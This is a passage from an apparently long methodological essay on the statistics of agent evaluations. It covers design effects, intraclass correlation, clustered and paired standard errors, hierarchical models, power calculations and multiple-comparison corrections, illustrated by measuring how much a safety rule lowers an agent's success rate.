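| Bjarnason and colleagues | 10 | 500 | 3 |
| Baek and colleagues, each institute | 10 | 12 | 3 |

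Potham's detour layout is a single task, regardless of how many trials he ran on it. Sah and colleagues used enough airline tasks to support a rough claim about similar tasks, but they tested only two models.

Even an evaluation with 500 tasks leaves some uncertainty about performance on other tasks. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview's score varied between full passes with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the average of ten passes has a standard error of about 0.5 points across reruns of the same 500 tasks. As an estimate of performance on similar software problems, that average has a standard error of about 1.6 points, because a different 500 problems might have been easier or harder.

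In guidance for the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the guidance, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

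The distinction can decide whether a safety rule appears to reduce performance. Suppose an agent attempts six tasks ten times each, with and without a rule:

| Task | Successes without the rule | Successes with the rule | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 80 |
| D | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| F | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| All | 50 of 60 | 40 of 60 | 17 |

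If the agent will only do these six tasks, the trials are the only source of uncertainty. The standard error of the loss is 6 points and the 95% interval runs from 5 to 29 points, so the rule does lower performance. If the agent will do other tasks of the same kind, the six losses in the last column are the observations. They have a standard deviation of 31 points, so their average has a standard error of 31/√6, or 13 points. With six values, the 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors each way, from −16 to 50 points. The developer can't tell whether the rule lowers performance on such tasks, because nearly all of the loss comes from task C and nobody knows how common tasks like C are.

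Treating all 120 trials as independent gives an interval of 1 to 32 points, which is too wide for the claim about these six tasks and much too narrow for the claim about other tasks.

### How many trials effectively count

The design effect shows how much information an experiment loses when several trials share a task. If each task has m trials and the results of two trials of the same task have a correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho), then

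design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective number of trials is the total number of trials divided by the design effect. It equals the total when ρ is 0, because trials of the same task are then uncorrelated, and falls to the number of tasks when ρ is 1, because every trial of a task then has the same result and the design effect is m.

With ten trials per task and a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between trials of the same task, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so 60 trials spread over six tasks are equivalent to about 11 independent trials. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 15 percentage points, whereas the formula for independent trials gives 6.5. A ρ of 0.5 is realistic for agents, since DeepSWE-preview's success rate of 34.4% and its standard deviation between passes imply almost exactly that value.

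Repeating the same tasks soon adds little information. Running each of the six tasks 100 times gives 600 trials, but the design effect rises to 50.5, so they count as about 12 independent trials. More repeats cannot raise that count above the number of tasks divided by ρ, which is 12 here. Sixty different tasks attempted once each would count as 60.

When researchers compare two conditions on the same tasks, the uncertainty from tasks depends on how much the loss varies between them, not on how hard they are. In the example, task E is much harder than task F, but neither shows a loss, so their difference in difficulty adds no uncertainty. Task C adds uncertainty because its loss differs from theirs.

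In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens when researchers ignore some of these sources of uncertainty. Their benchmark has 387 kinds of task in 15 phone apps, and each task can run with different data, colours and starting screens. They calculated intervals with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples an experiment's own results, with replacement, and measures how much the average varies between samples. When they resampled only the repeated attempts, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 17% of the time. Also resampling the variations in data and appearance raised this to 56%, and resampling the tasks as well raised it to 95%.

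*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to resample grouped data. The cluster bootstrap draws whole groups and keeps everything in them, while the hierarchical bootstrap draws groups and then draws again within each group. In an agent evaluation, each task would be a group and its trials would be the members. The hierarchical bootstrap gives wider intervals, which can be somewhat too wide because each task's average already includes the noise of its trials, and the second draw adds that noise again.

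### Measuring how alike an agent's attempts are

The correlation ρ is also called the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = B / (B + W)

B is the variance of the tasks' true success rates, and W is the average variance between trials of the same task. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured it on two sets of questions for agents that can search the web. The first, GAIA, has 165 research questions at three levels of difficulty, and two agents attempted each question 64 times:

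| GAIA level | Questions | GPT-4o success rate | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-5 success rate | GPT-5 ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| 2 | 86 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| 3 | 26 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |

On 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests whether a model can combine facts from several documents, the ICC ranged from 0.496 to 0.735 across eight set-ups. (The abstract gives the maximum as 0.712, but the results table lists 0.735.) With ICCs between 0.3 and 0.77, ten trials of one task provide about as much information about tasks in general as one to three independent trials.

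At Level 2, GPT-5 attempted each of 86 questions 64 times, for a total of 5,504 trials. A formula in the paper that treats these trials as independent would give an interval of ±1.3 points. The results table instead gives ±9.3 points, which is right for a claim about similar questions. For that claim, the 5,504 trials are about as informative as 115 independent trials.

GPT-4o's ICC at Level 3 is low because the questions were almost uniformly too hard for it, which makes B small. It failed nearly all of them nearly every time, so its trials varied less than at Level 1 (W is about 0.04, against 0.08). It is therefore misleading for Mustahsan and colleagues to describe these results as close to random and an ICC below 0.5 as poor reliability.

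A measure that depends only on W avoids this problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calculates an agent's consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always or never completes it, and 0 if the agent completes it half the time. The variances that Mustahsan and colleagues published imply a consistency for GPT-4o of about 0.83 at Level 3 and 0.69 at Level 1, while ICC ranks the two levels in the opposite order.

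For the same reason, we should not accept their advice to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now completes it half the time has improved, although its results vary more. We should use the standard error of a gain to judge whether it is real.

Their advice on repeats is more useful. They recommend reporting the ICC with the success rate, and find that it settles after 8 to 16 trials per question at Levels 1 and 2 and about 32 at Level 3. However, much of this settling comes from how they estimate B. They use the variance of the questions' average scores, which with T trials per question estimates B + W/T, so a small T makes the ICC look too high. For GPT-4o at Level 1, this bias alone would raise the ICC from 0.56 with 64 trials to 0.64 with two, close to the 0.65 they report for two. Subtracting W/T can give a usable estimate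 from fewer trials.

They also advise spending a fixed budget on more tasks before more trials per task. With 400 trials in total, they calculate that 100 tasks with four trials each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 trials each. This assumes that B is five times W, a higher ratio than any they measured, but the reduction is still 65% when B equals W.

### Clustered and paired standard errors

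Much current practice goes back to Miller, who adapted clustered standard errors from the social sciences to language model evaluations. His formula starts from the ordinary standard error, SE, and adds a term for trials that belong together:

clustered SE = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here n is the number of scores, s̄ is their average, and the sum covers every pair of different scores i and j in the same cluster, counted in both orders. If two scores in a cluster fall on the same side of the average, the product of their deviations from s̄ is positive and increases the standard error. If scores in a cluster are unrelated, these products tend to cancel.

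Miller's clusters were groups of related questions. On MGSM, a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. Squaring this ratio gives a design effect of 3.5, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28. On DROP, a test with many questions about each passage of text, the ratio was 3.05.

For repeated trials, he recommends averaging the trials of each task and calculating the standard error from those averages, which is simpler and gives nearly the same result. To compare two conditions, researchers subtract one condition's average from the other's for each task and treat the differences as the data, as in the six-task example.

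The clustered formula works poorly with very few tasks. With six tasks, its standard error is about 9% too small. If the interval also uses the usual multiplier of 1.96 instead of 2.57, it is about 30% too narrow.

Miller also shows that repeating questions has diminishing returns. If the success rates of different questions are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the overall score by a third, and asking it six times cuts it by five ninths. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Lowering the temperature is not a substitute for repeats. In his example with true/false questions, a temperature of zero removes the variation between trials but triples the variation between questions, because the model now gets each question either always right or always wrong. The score from one pass is then as noisy as before, and repeats no longer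 help.

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, followed most of this approach in a customer-service experiment. Their design would also work well for testing a safety rule. They gave agents either a written plan for the task or an equally long jumble of words from the company's policy, to control for prompt length. They compared 265 pairs of trials matched by model and task. The plan raised success by 7.2 points, with a 90% interval of 1.2 to 13.4, calculated by resampling whole tasks. A 95% interval would run from about 0 to 14, so the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The estimated gain stayed positive whichever model they left out, so it didn't depend on any single model. But this check doesn't measure how much a model outside the experiment would gain.

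### When one model appears to lose more than another

Models clearly differ in how they react to rules, but a wide spread of measured losses can be partly noise. Suppose six models lose 0, 10, 15, 25, 30 and 40 points, each with a standard error of 10, roughly what 40 independent trials per condition would give. With errors that large, these results would not establish that some models follow the rule without any loss while others are severely impaired by it.

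A simple test checks whether the models' losses differ by more than chance would explain. It divides each model's difference from the average loss (20 points) by that model's standard error, squares the results and adds them up, which gives 10.5. If all six models had the same true loss, this sum would average 5 and would be at least 10.5 about 6% of the time. The observed losses, which range from 0 to 40 points, are therefore just about compatible with a true loss of 20 points for every model.

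With ten trials per condition, chance produces even larger apparent differences between models. If a rule lowered every model's success rate from 80% to 50%, each measured loss would have a standard error of 20 points. The largest and smallest of six measured losses would typically be about 50 points apart, even though the true loss was 30 points for every model.

To show that model A loses more than model B, researchers have to test the difference between the two differences:

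(A without the rule − A with it) − (B without the rule − B with it)

If two models' performance losses from safety rules are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). When both losses are equally precise, this is √2, or about 1.4, times the standard error of one loss. If both models attempted the same tasks, calculating the difference for each task and averaging the results is better, because some tasks may cause trouble for every model.

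Under the CaMeL defence, GPT-4.1 lost 40 points and GPT-5.5 lost 13. If we treat all the results as independent, the interval for this 27-point difference is about 10 to 44, so GPT-4.1 did lose more. Claude Fable 5 lost 15 points, 2 more than GPT-5.5, but the interval for that difference is −15 to 20, so we can't tell which of the two lost more.

To show that two models differ, an evaluation has to compare their losses directly. A common shortcut is to test each model separately and conclude that they differ because only one loss is significant. Suppose model A loses 20 points and model B loses 12, each with a margin of error of 18 points. Only A's loss is significant, but the difference between the losses is 8 points with a margin of 25, so that difference is not significant. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), a paper on evaluation statistics from the UK AI Security Institute, takes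 the same shortcut with task difficulty. It reports that more reasoning effort helped OpenAI's o1 on easy and medium GAIA tasks. The interval for hard tasks included zero, and the paper concludes that more effort was "not effective on hard tasks". But GAIA has only 26 hard tasks, so that estimate is probably the least precise of the three, and a direct comparison would be needed to show that the effects differ.

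Comparing only the models with the smallest and largest losses also overstates the evidence that models differ. In the example with six models, the losses of 0 and 40 are 2.8 standard errors apart, which gives a p-value of 0.005. But six models form 15 pairs, and these two are the furthest apart. Multiplying the p-value by 15 to correct for choosing among the pairs gives 0.07.

### Estimating tasks and models together

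A hierarchical model is a statistical model that estimates the variation between tasks, between AI models and between trials in one calculation. For an experiment on a safety rule, it could look like this:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a + taskᵢ + modelⱼ − rule × (b + dⱼ + eᵢ)

Here p is the chance that AI model j completes task i, and "rule" is 1 if the rule is present and 0 if it isn't. The terms taskᵢ and modelⱼ account for differences in task difficulty and model capability. The average effect of the rule is b, dⱼ is how far the effect on model j differs from that average, and eᵢ is how far the effect on task i differs from it. The calculation uses a bell curve around zero for each term that varies by task or model, and estimates the curve's width. If researchers leave out eᵢ, they assume the rule is equally harmful on every task, and the interval for b is too narrow whenever there are tasks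 like task C.

The left side of the equation is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps p between 0% and 100%. As a result, the same effect can mean different losses in percentage points. If a rule divides the odds of success by four, a model that used to complete 80% of its tasks falls to 50%, a loss of 30 points, while one that completed 95% falls to 83%, a loss of 12, although dⱼ is the same for both. Researchers who report that one model loses more than another should say whether they mean percentage points or log-odds.

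Hierarchical models also correct for noise in the individual estimates by pulling each one towards the average, more strongly when there is less data for each model. Statisticians call this partial pooling. In the example with six models, the measured losses have a variance of 210 (in squared points), and the standard error of 10 accounts for 100 of that. The remaining 110, or about 52% of the variance, appears to reflect real differences between the models, so each loss moves roughly halfway towards the average of 20. The model that lost 40 points gets an estimate of about 30, and the one that lost nothing gets about 10.

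Luettgau and colleagues offer free software for this kind of analysis. Their reasoning-effort experiment is a convenient template because it estimates the effect of a condition separately for each model. They ran four models on GAIA, with about ten trials per task in each setting, and collected 11,650 results. They varied reasoning effort for only two of the models. On most tasks, a model either always succeeded or always failed. A version of the analysis that gave each task its own success rate fitted these results better than one that did not.

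Less convincingly, they conclude that two models perform equally well if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. With only five trials each, two models can easily have almost identical intervals because both intervals are very wide. An equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance is safer.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, an ICML 2026 paper, compares hierarchical models with three simpler methods: ordinary confidence intervals, a bootstrap of individual items and a cluster bootstrap. Methods that did not account for the grouping of the data gave biased estimates that could make models appear to differ when they did not. The cluster bootstrap did account for it, but its estimates changed considerably when there was less data. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning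 were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

These hierarchical models are Bayesian, so they combine the data with a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before anyone sees the results. A strong prior, however, keeps an estimate stable even if the estimate is wrong. In their equation for reasoning effort, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that puts 95% of the probability on a standard deviation below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or about 5 percentage points for an agent that succeeds half the time. Using that prior for dⱼ with four or six models would make the models' losses look similar unless the data strongly contradicted it. Researchers should report how the result changes with a wider prior.

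*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) mentions that priors are hard to choose and that hierarchical models take more computing than a bootstrap. Arawjo accepts that Bayesian methods are more principled for small studies, but he left them out of his software and leaves them for future work.

NIST's guidance favours the same family of models, under the name "generalized linear mixed models". Keller and colleagues applied them to results from 22 language models on three sets of questions. For generalized accuracy, the estimates were similar to those from simple averaging, and the intervals were narrower. NIST attributes part of this precision to extra assumptions, which evaluators can partly check. Mixed models can also reveal differences that an average hides. The language models scored about 83% on both word problems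 about tables and questions about logical fallacies, but they answered each table question more consistently. None of these tests involved agents, so they don't show how well the method works with a dozen tasks and a few language models.

### Are the tested models a sample?

Everything so far about tasks applies to models too, except that it is less clear whether to treat the tested models as a sample. In the example with six models, the average loss is 20 points, and its uncertainty depends on this choice. If the six are the only models of interest, the standard error of the average is 10/√6, or about 4 points, and the interval runs from 12 to 28. If they are a random sample from a larger population, the standard error comes from the spread of the six losses, and the interval runs from 5 to 35. If the same experiment were run on a seventh model from that population, the range for its measured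 loss would be −20 to 60.

One reason to treat models as fixed is that researchers don't sample them from a known population. They pick models that are well known, cheap or available that month, often several from the same company. D'Oro and colleagues make the same argument about the 15 apps in their benchmark, which they never redraw because they selected them deliberately. Six models also give a poor estimate of how much models vary, since the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.5 times the observed value. Finally, a developer choosing between three particular models cares about those three rather than a hypothetical population of models.

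The reason to treat the models as a sample is that researchers make claims about models in general. The claim that safety rules lower the performance of language model agents covers even models that don't exist yet. The interval of 12 to 28 can't support that claim, because it was calculated as if the tested models were the only ones that mattered. Developers also replace their models every few months, so the model they will use is often one that wasn't tested. For this reason, the sign test on Potham's six models treated each model as one observation.

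Researchers can reasonably use the narrower interval if their title and abstract mention only the tested models. A general claim needs the wider interval, which is still optimistic because next year's models are not a random draw from the same population as this year's. In either case, researchers should publish the loss for each model with its own interval so that readers can calculate the other interval themselves.

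When every model attempts every task, adding models does not reduce the uncertainty about tasks. An unusual task affects all the models at once, and averaging over more of them leaves its influence in place. The variance of the average loss is approximately

(variance between tasks)/(number of tasks) + (variance between models)/(number of models) + (variance between trials)/(total trials per condition)

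The first two variances describe how much the true loss differs from task to task and from model to model. Researchers leave out the first if their claim covers only the tested tasks, and the second if it covers only the tested models. A fourth term would account for the rule hurting different models on different tasks.

Suppose the loss has a standard deviation of 20 points between tasks, 15 between models, and 60 between single pairs of trials. With six tasks and six models, the standard errors are:

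| The claim covers | 10 trials per task, model and condition | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| These models on these tasks | 3.2 points | 1.0 |
| Other models on these tasks | 6.9 points | 6.2 |
| These models on other tasks | 8.8 points | 8.2 |
| Other models on other tasks | 10.7 points | 10.3 |

Running 100 trials of each task instead of 10 would increase the total from 720 trials to 7,200 but reduce the standard error for the broadest claim by less than half a point. Doubling the number of tasks to twelve, with ten trials each, would require only 1,440 trials and reduce the standard error to 8.7 points.

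## How many trials it takes to tell a loss from noise

With ten trials per condition, an experiment can reliably detect a safety rule's effect only if the rule eliminates most of an agent's successes. Detecting a fall in success rate from 80% to 70% takes about 300 trials per condition, and more if many of those trials repeat the same tasks.

### Power and sample size

Researchers usually set the significance threshold at 5% and aim for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a loss of a given size.

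The calculation starts from the standard error. An estimated loss is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true loss is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate exceeds the threshold about half the time, so the power is 50%. For 80% power, the true loss has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. With n independent trials per condition and true success rates r₁ and r₂, this gives

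n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂) ] / (r₁ − r₂)²

The first factor is about 7.85. For a fall from 80% to 50%, n is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.25)/0.09, which rounds up to 36. The last column of the table uses a standard correction to estimate how many trials Fisher's exact test needs.

| Success without the rule | Success with the rule | Trials per condition, by the formula | Trials for Fisher's test (approximate) |
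|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 7 | 13 |
| 80% | 50% | 36 | 45 |
| 80% | 60% | 79 | 91 |
| 80% | 70% | 291 | 313 |
| 80% | 75% | 1,091 | 1,134 |

Detecting a loss half as large takes roughly four times as many trials. The number also depends on the starting rate. By the formula, detecting a fall from 95% to 85% takes only 138 trials, because results near 100% vary less.

The formula gives too few trials in the top row, where a bell curve describes the results poorly. With seven trials per condition, Fisher's test would detect the fall to 20% only 45% of the time. With ten trials per condition, the formula gives a smallest detectable fall of about 53 points, from 80% to 27%. Fisher's test would detect that fall about half the time. To be detected 80% of the time, a fall would have to be about 68 points.

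Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 full passes with 80% power and 15 with 95% power.

Showing that a rule causes no important loss is even harder. If an agent's true success rate is 80% in both conditions, an equivalence test with a 10-point margin needs about 275 trials per condition for 80% power, and one with a 5-point margin needs about 1,100. For an agent that succeeds 25% of the time, as Sah and colleagues' agents did on the airline tasks, a 10-point margin needs about 320 trials per condition, and their study had 150.

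Some benchmarks run far fewer trials than they need. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through psychology experiments, includes a test of whether the agents prefer to spare people who obey the law. According to its appendix, detecting a preference as strong as the one found in people takes about fifty trials, and the first version has six.

### How pairing and clustering change the numbers

If the agent attempts each task once with the rule and once without it, a paired analysis usually needs fewer trials. The bracket in the formula is then replaced by

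(share of tasks whose outcome changes) − (loss)²

Suppose a rule lowers success from 80% to 60% because the agent now fails 22% of the tasks that it passed without the rule and passes 2% that it failed. The outcome changes on 24% of tasks, so the bracketed term is 0.24 − 0.20² = 0.20 instead of 0.40, and about 40 tasks are enough instead of 79. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the two conditions.

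A reduction of that size is realistic. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of a paired difference is usually close to the variance of one model's score, or half the variance of an unpaired comparison. However, these pairs were different models, not the same model with and without a rule.

*Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of how agents hand requirements to each other, gives an example of such a calculation. The study fixed its plan in advance and assumed that outcomes would differ in 20–25% of pairs. With 144 pairs and a significance threshold of 1.67% to allow for several tests, it calculated 80% power to detect differences of about 12 percentage points. The paper described another comparison, with 48 pairs, as adequate only for differences of at least 30 points.

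Clustering, by contrast, increases the number of trials needed. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% takes 79 independent trials. With ten trials per task and different tasks in the two conditions, the earlier design effect of 5.5 raises that to about 435.

Miller combines pairing and repeats in one formula for the number of tasks:

number of tasks = 7.85 × (V + W₁/K + W₂/K) / (loss)²

V is the variance of the true loss between tasks, W₁ and W₂ are the average variances between trials of the same task in the two conditions, and K is the number of trials per task and condition. Repeating trials shrinks only the W₁ and W₂ terms. In Miller's example with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. These figures should be 12.9 and 6.8, because he uses 1/9 for V where his assumptions imply 1/12. The same error raises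 his estimate of the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point difference from about 727 to 969.

### Six tasks or forty

Suppose a researcher can run 120 trials per condition, either as 6 tasks run 20 times each or as 40 tasks run 3 times each. The table shows the smallest fall from 80% that each design would detect with 80% power. I assumed a correlation of 0.5 between trials of the same task in the same condition, and a true loss that varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points. I also used the larger multipliers needed when there are few tasks.

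| What the researcher compares | 6 tasks, 20 trials each | 40 tasks, 3 trials each |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks in each condition | 54 points | 23 points |
| The same tasks in both conditions, for a claim about similar tasks | 32 points | 15 points |
| The same tasks in both conditions, for a claim about only those tasks | 11 points | 11 points |

When the claim extends to similar tasks that weren't tested, the 40-task design can detect losses less than half as large as the design with fewer tasks can, using the same number of trials. It has no advantage if the agent will only do the tested tasks. Writing 40 tasks also takes more work, and someone has to check that each one has a permitted route.

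Researchers can avoid some of that work by using a subset of an existing benchmark. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, used published results to test how large the subset has to be. Huang added the results one task at a time, in random order, and checked when they led to the same conclusion as the full benchmark about which of two agents was better. A subset was large enough if at most 5% of conclusions were wrong in either direction and at most a quarter of comparisons remained undecided.

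A reliable subset required 15% of the 585 tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday phone and computer apps, and 25% of the 278 tasks in τ-bench. SWE-bench Verified required 90%, partly because the subset had to represent every software project in proportion. The smaller SWE-bench Lite was still not reliable enough at 95%. No fixed percentage is therefore reliable for every benchmark. Huang's test also treats the full benchmark's conclusion as correct, so it leaves out uncertainty about tasks outside the benchmark.

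Choosing the cheapest tasks first was a bad strategy. On τ-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks accounted for only 11.5% of the total cost, but it never covered all three types of customer service and missed four of the five real differences of more than 5 points between agents. A subset of short tasks could similarly miss a safety rule's effect if the rule mainly lowers performance on long ones.

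### Why significant results from small studies are too large

A small experiment can find a significant loss only if the measured loss is large. If the true loss is moderate, only experiments in which chance made the loss look bigger will reach significance. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) call the average factor by which significant results overestimate the true effect the exaggeration ratio. This ratio is only 1.12 at 80% power, but it rises quickly once power falls below 50%.

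For example, suppose a rule lowers success from 80% to 60%, and researchers run ten trials per condition. The standard error of the difference is 20 points, equal to the true loss. Gelman and Carlin give the power in this case as 17%, and the corresponding exaggeration ratio is about 2.5.

The exact figure for Fisher's test is worse: only about 6% of such experiments reach significance. In those that do, the measured loss averages 58 points, nearly three times the true loss. It can never be less than 50 points, because no smaller difference is significant with ten trials per condition. If researchers published only significant results, readers would conclude that a rule that eliminates a quarter of an agent's successes makes the agent almost useless.

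Gelman and Carlin use the example of a survey of 2,972 people, in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child (p = 0.015). Other research on birth ratios suggests that any real difference is well under 1 point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from such a survey would overstate its size eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

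They therefore advise researchers to do this calculation with a plausible effect size taken from outside the study. Few good outside estimates exist for safety rules, so researchers would have to try several values.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the ratio does not help researchers design studies or interpret results properly. It recommends reporting the critical effect size, which is the smallest estimate that would be significant (50 points in the example). Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, says he would not typically use the tools himself because he prefers not to summarise results by significance. The two sides disagree about the best remedy, but both accept that selecting significant results inflates effects. Publishing every estimate with its interval largely removes that selection.

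### Reporting the largest of many losses

Choosing the largest of many measured losses exaggerates the true loss in the same way. Potham tested six models on six layouts with a permitted route, making 36 comparisons with ten trials per condition. If the rule had no effect and every true success rate were 80%, the largest of the 36 measured losses would still be at least 30 points in 95% of such experiments and at least 40 points in 58%. His headline loss of 66 points is much less prone to this exaggeration because it combines all six models in one layout.

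Significance tests also need a correction when many are run together. If each of 36 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 84%. Fisher's test is so conservative with ten trials that this chance would be about 24% in this example, still far above 5%.

A common remedy is Holm's method. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. It then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the previous one to match it. The correction has to cover every comparison the researchers made. When Chandrahas examined the gaps between neighbours in a ranking of nine models, he corrected for all 36 possible pairs, not just the eight neighbouring ones.

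With ten trials per condition and 36 comparisons, the largest fall must be at least 80 points to remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The correction matters less in a larger experiment. By the formula, a single comparison needs about twice as many trials to keep 80% power after correction for 36 tests, and about three times as many for 720.

Researchers can avoid most of this by choosing one main comparison in advance, such as the average loss over all models and layouts. If they then notice a large fall in one layout, they can run new trials there and report the new estimate. They should not keep adding trials until the result becomes significant, because checking five times at equal intervals and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. *Signed but Not Safe* ruled this out with an advance commitment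 not to add samples after seeing results.

### The dispute over normal-approximation intervals

Bowyer and colleagues argue against using normal-approximation intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points. They simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each.

The normal intervals were too narrow for a single success rate, for the difference between two models, and for paired differences. When questions came in related groups and samples were small, neither the ordinary intervals nor those based on clustered standard errors contained the true value often enough. The bootstrap also failed, and only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups did well at every sample size.

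For comparisons, they recommend Bayesian intervals calculated from the starting assumption that all success rates are equally likely. For 8 successes in 10 against 2 in 10, the interval for the loss is about 14 to 80 percentage points, close to the 16 to 80 from Newcombe's method.

Users of clustered normal methods can reasonably reply that, in a study with 40 tasks or more, choosing the wrong unit of analysis is a much bigger mistake than assuming a normal distribution. In the simulations with 100 questions, the normal intervals for a single rate were only about 10% too narrow. Ignoring clusters can make an interval three times too narrow, as Miller found on one reading test. Bowyer and colleagues accept that normal methods are usually sufficient when their assumptions hold, and say they worded their title to avoid implying a fixed cut-off.

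Users of these methods can also replace the multiplier of 1.96 with the larger one from the t-distribution, which is 2.57 for six tasks and 2.05 for thirty. When Bowyer and colleagues tried this for comparisons between two models on independent questions, the intervals contained the true difference more often but were more than 100 points wide in the smallest samples. The researchers did not publish a similar test for averages over several trials of each task, where the method should work better because averages follow a bell curve more closely than single pass-or-fail results.

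Their main simulations also give the Bayesian method an advantage, because they drew the true rates from the same distribution that it assumes. When they repeated the simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal ones, but were sometimes too wide in small samples.

With 40 tasks, either a normal or a Bayesian interval is acceptable if the analysis treats tasks as the unit. With six, adding tasks would help more than using a better formula, because a normal interval with the usual multiplier is clearly too narrow and a Bayesian interval depends heavily on its assumptions about variation between tasks.

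### When a few trials are enough

A small pilot makes sense if its only purpose is to find very large effects, such as a new rule stopping an agent from working at all. If the rule lowers success from 80% to 14%, as in Potham's detour layout, ten independent trials per condition give Fisher's test about 76% power. Running hundreds of trials to find such a failure would waste money, especially if the developer will reword the rule anyway.

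Sometimes one trial is informative. Wang points out that nobody would object to a sample size of one if a model solved an important open problem, because success by luck is so unlikely. One violation also proves that the agent can break the rule.

A small pilot that shows no loss can rule out only a very large one. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 trials both with and without a rule, Newcombe's 95% interval for the loss runs from −34 to 34 percentage points.

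A pilot's estimate is also a poor basis for planning the main experiment. If researchers used a measured fall of 66 points in the formula, they would run six trials per condition, but they would need 20 if the true fall were 40 points. Gelman and Carlin warn that preliminary estimates often lead to studies that are too small. They are also wary of planning around the smallest effect that would matter, since the true effect may be smaller still, but doing so is sensible for a developer who would accept any smaller loss.

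### Thirty trials per cell in long conversations

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) used a larger design to test whether agents forget rules during long conversations. Twelve models worked through a simulated server problem. Early on, each model read a policy with three requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, each model had to write a long summary, and a program checked whether the summary followed each rule.

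Most combinations of model, conversation length and version of the experiment had 30 trials. Gamage used Wilson intervals for adherence rates and resampled the trials to estimate how many turns it took for adherence to fall below 50%. For Mistral Large 3, the estimate was 10.6 turns, with an interval of 5.0 to 16.7.

Mistral Large 3 obeyed the bullet-point rule in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but always included the incident number. Newcombe's interval for the 40-point fall is 15 to 59 points, so the larger sample shows that compliance fell in this scenario but does not measure the fall precisely. By the formula, 30 trials per condition can reliably detect a fall from 80% only if it is about 33 points or more.

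The headline result also comes from just one of five prohibitions in one of the most affected models. At turn 25, the same model still obeyed three of the other four prohibitions in 87–100% of trials. Gamage planned a Holm correction for 720 tests, which is good practice. However, results for individual rules were available from only four models, enough for at most 240 of those tests.

Other numbers in the paper don't match. It reports 4,416 trials, but the counts for the 12 models add up to 4,776. It gives the number of resamples as 2,000 in one place and 1,000 in another. It also says the difference between requirements and prohibitions has a p-value below 10⁻⁹ in each of three models, but its results give 0.00096 for one and 0.000016 for another. Both p-values are still small, but a reader has to recalculate them to know which figures are correct.

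Gamage ran every trial on the same scenario at temperature zero, so the intervals apply only to repeats of that conversation. The experiment measures adherence to formatting rules but doesn't score whether the agent solved the server problem, so it can't show whether following the rules made the agent worse at the task. The same design could measure this if it added a condition without the policy and a score for the work.

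### What a report must state

For readers to check a measured loss, researchers have to publish:

- the number of tasks, models and trials per task in each condition, including any trials they left out and why
- the number of successes and violations for every task, model and condition, and how they scored a trial that reached the goal by breaking the rule
- how they checked that each task has a permitted route
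- the prompts, model versions, temperature and agent software, and any differences between conditions besides the rule
- an interval for the loss itself, the method behind it, and whether it covers repeats of the same tasks, other tasks or other models
- the smallest loss that the experiment could detect with 80% power
- every comparison they made, which one they chose in advance, and how they corrected for the rest
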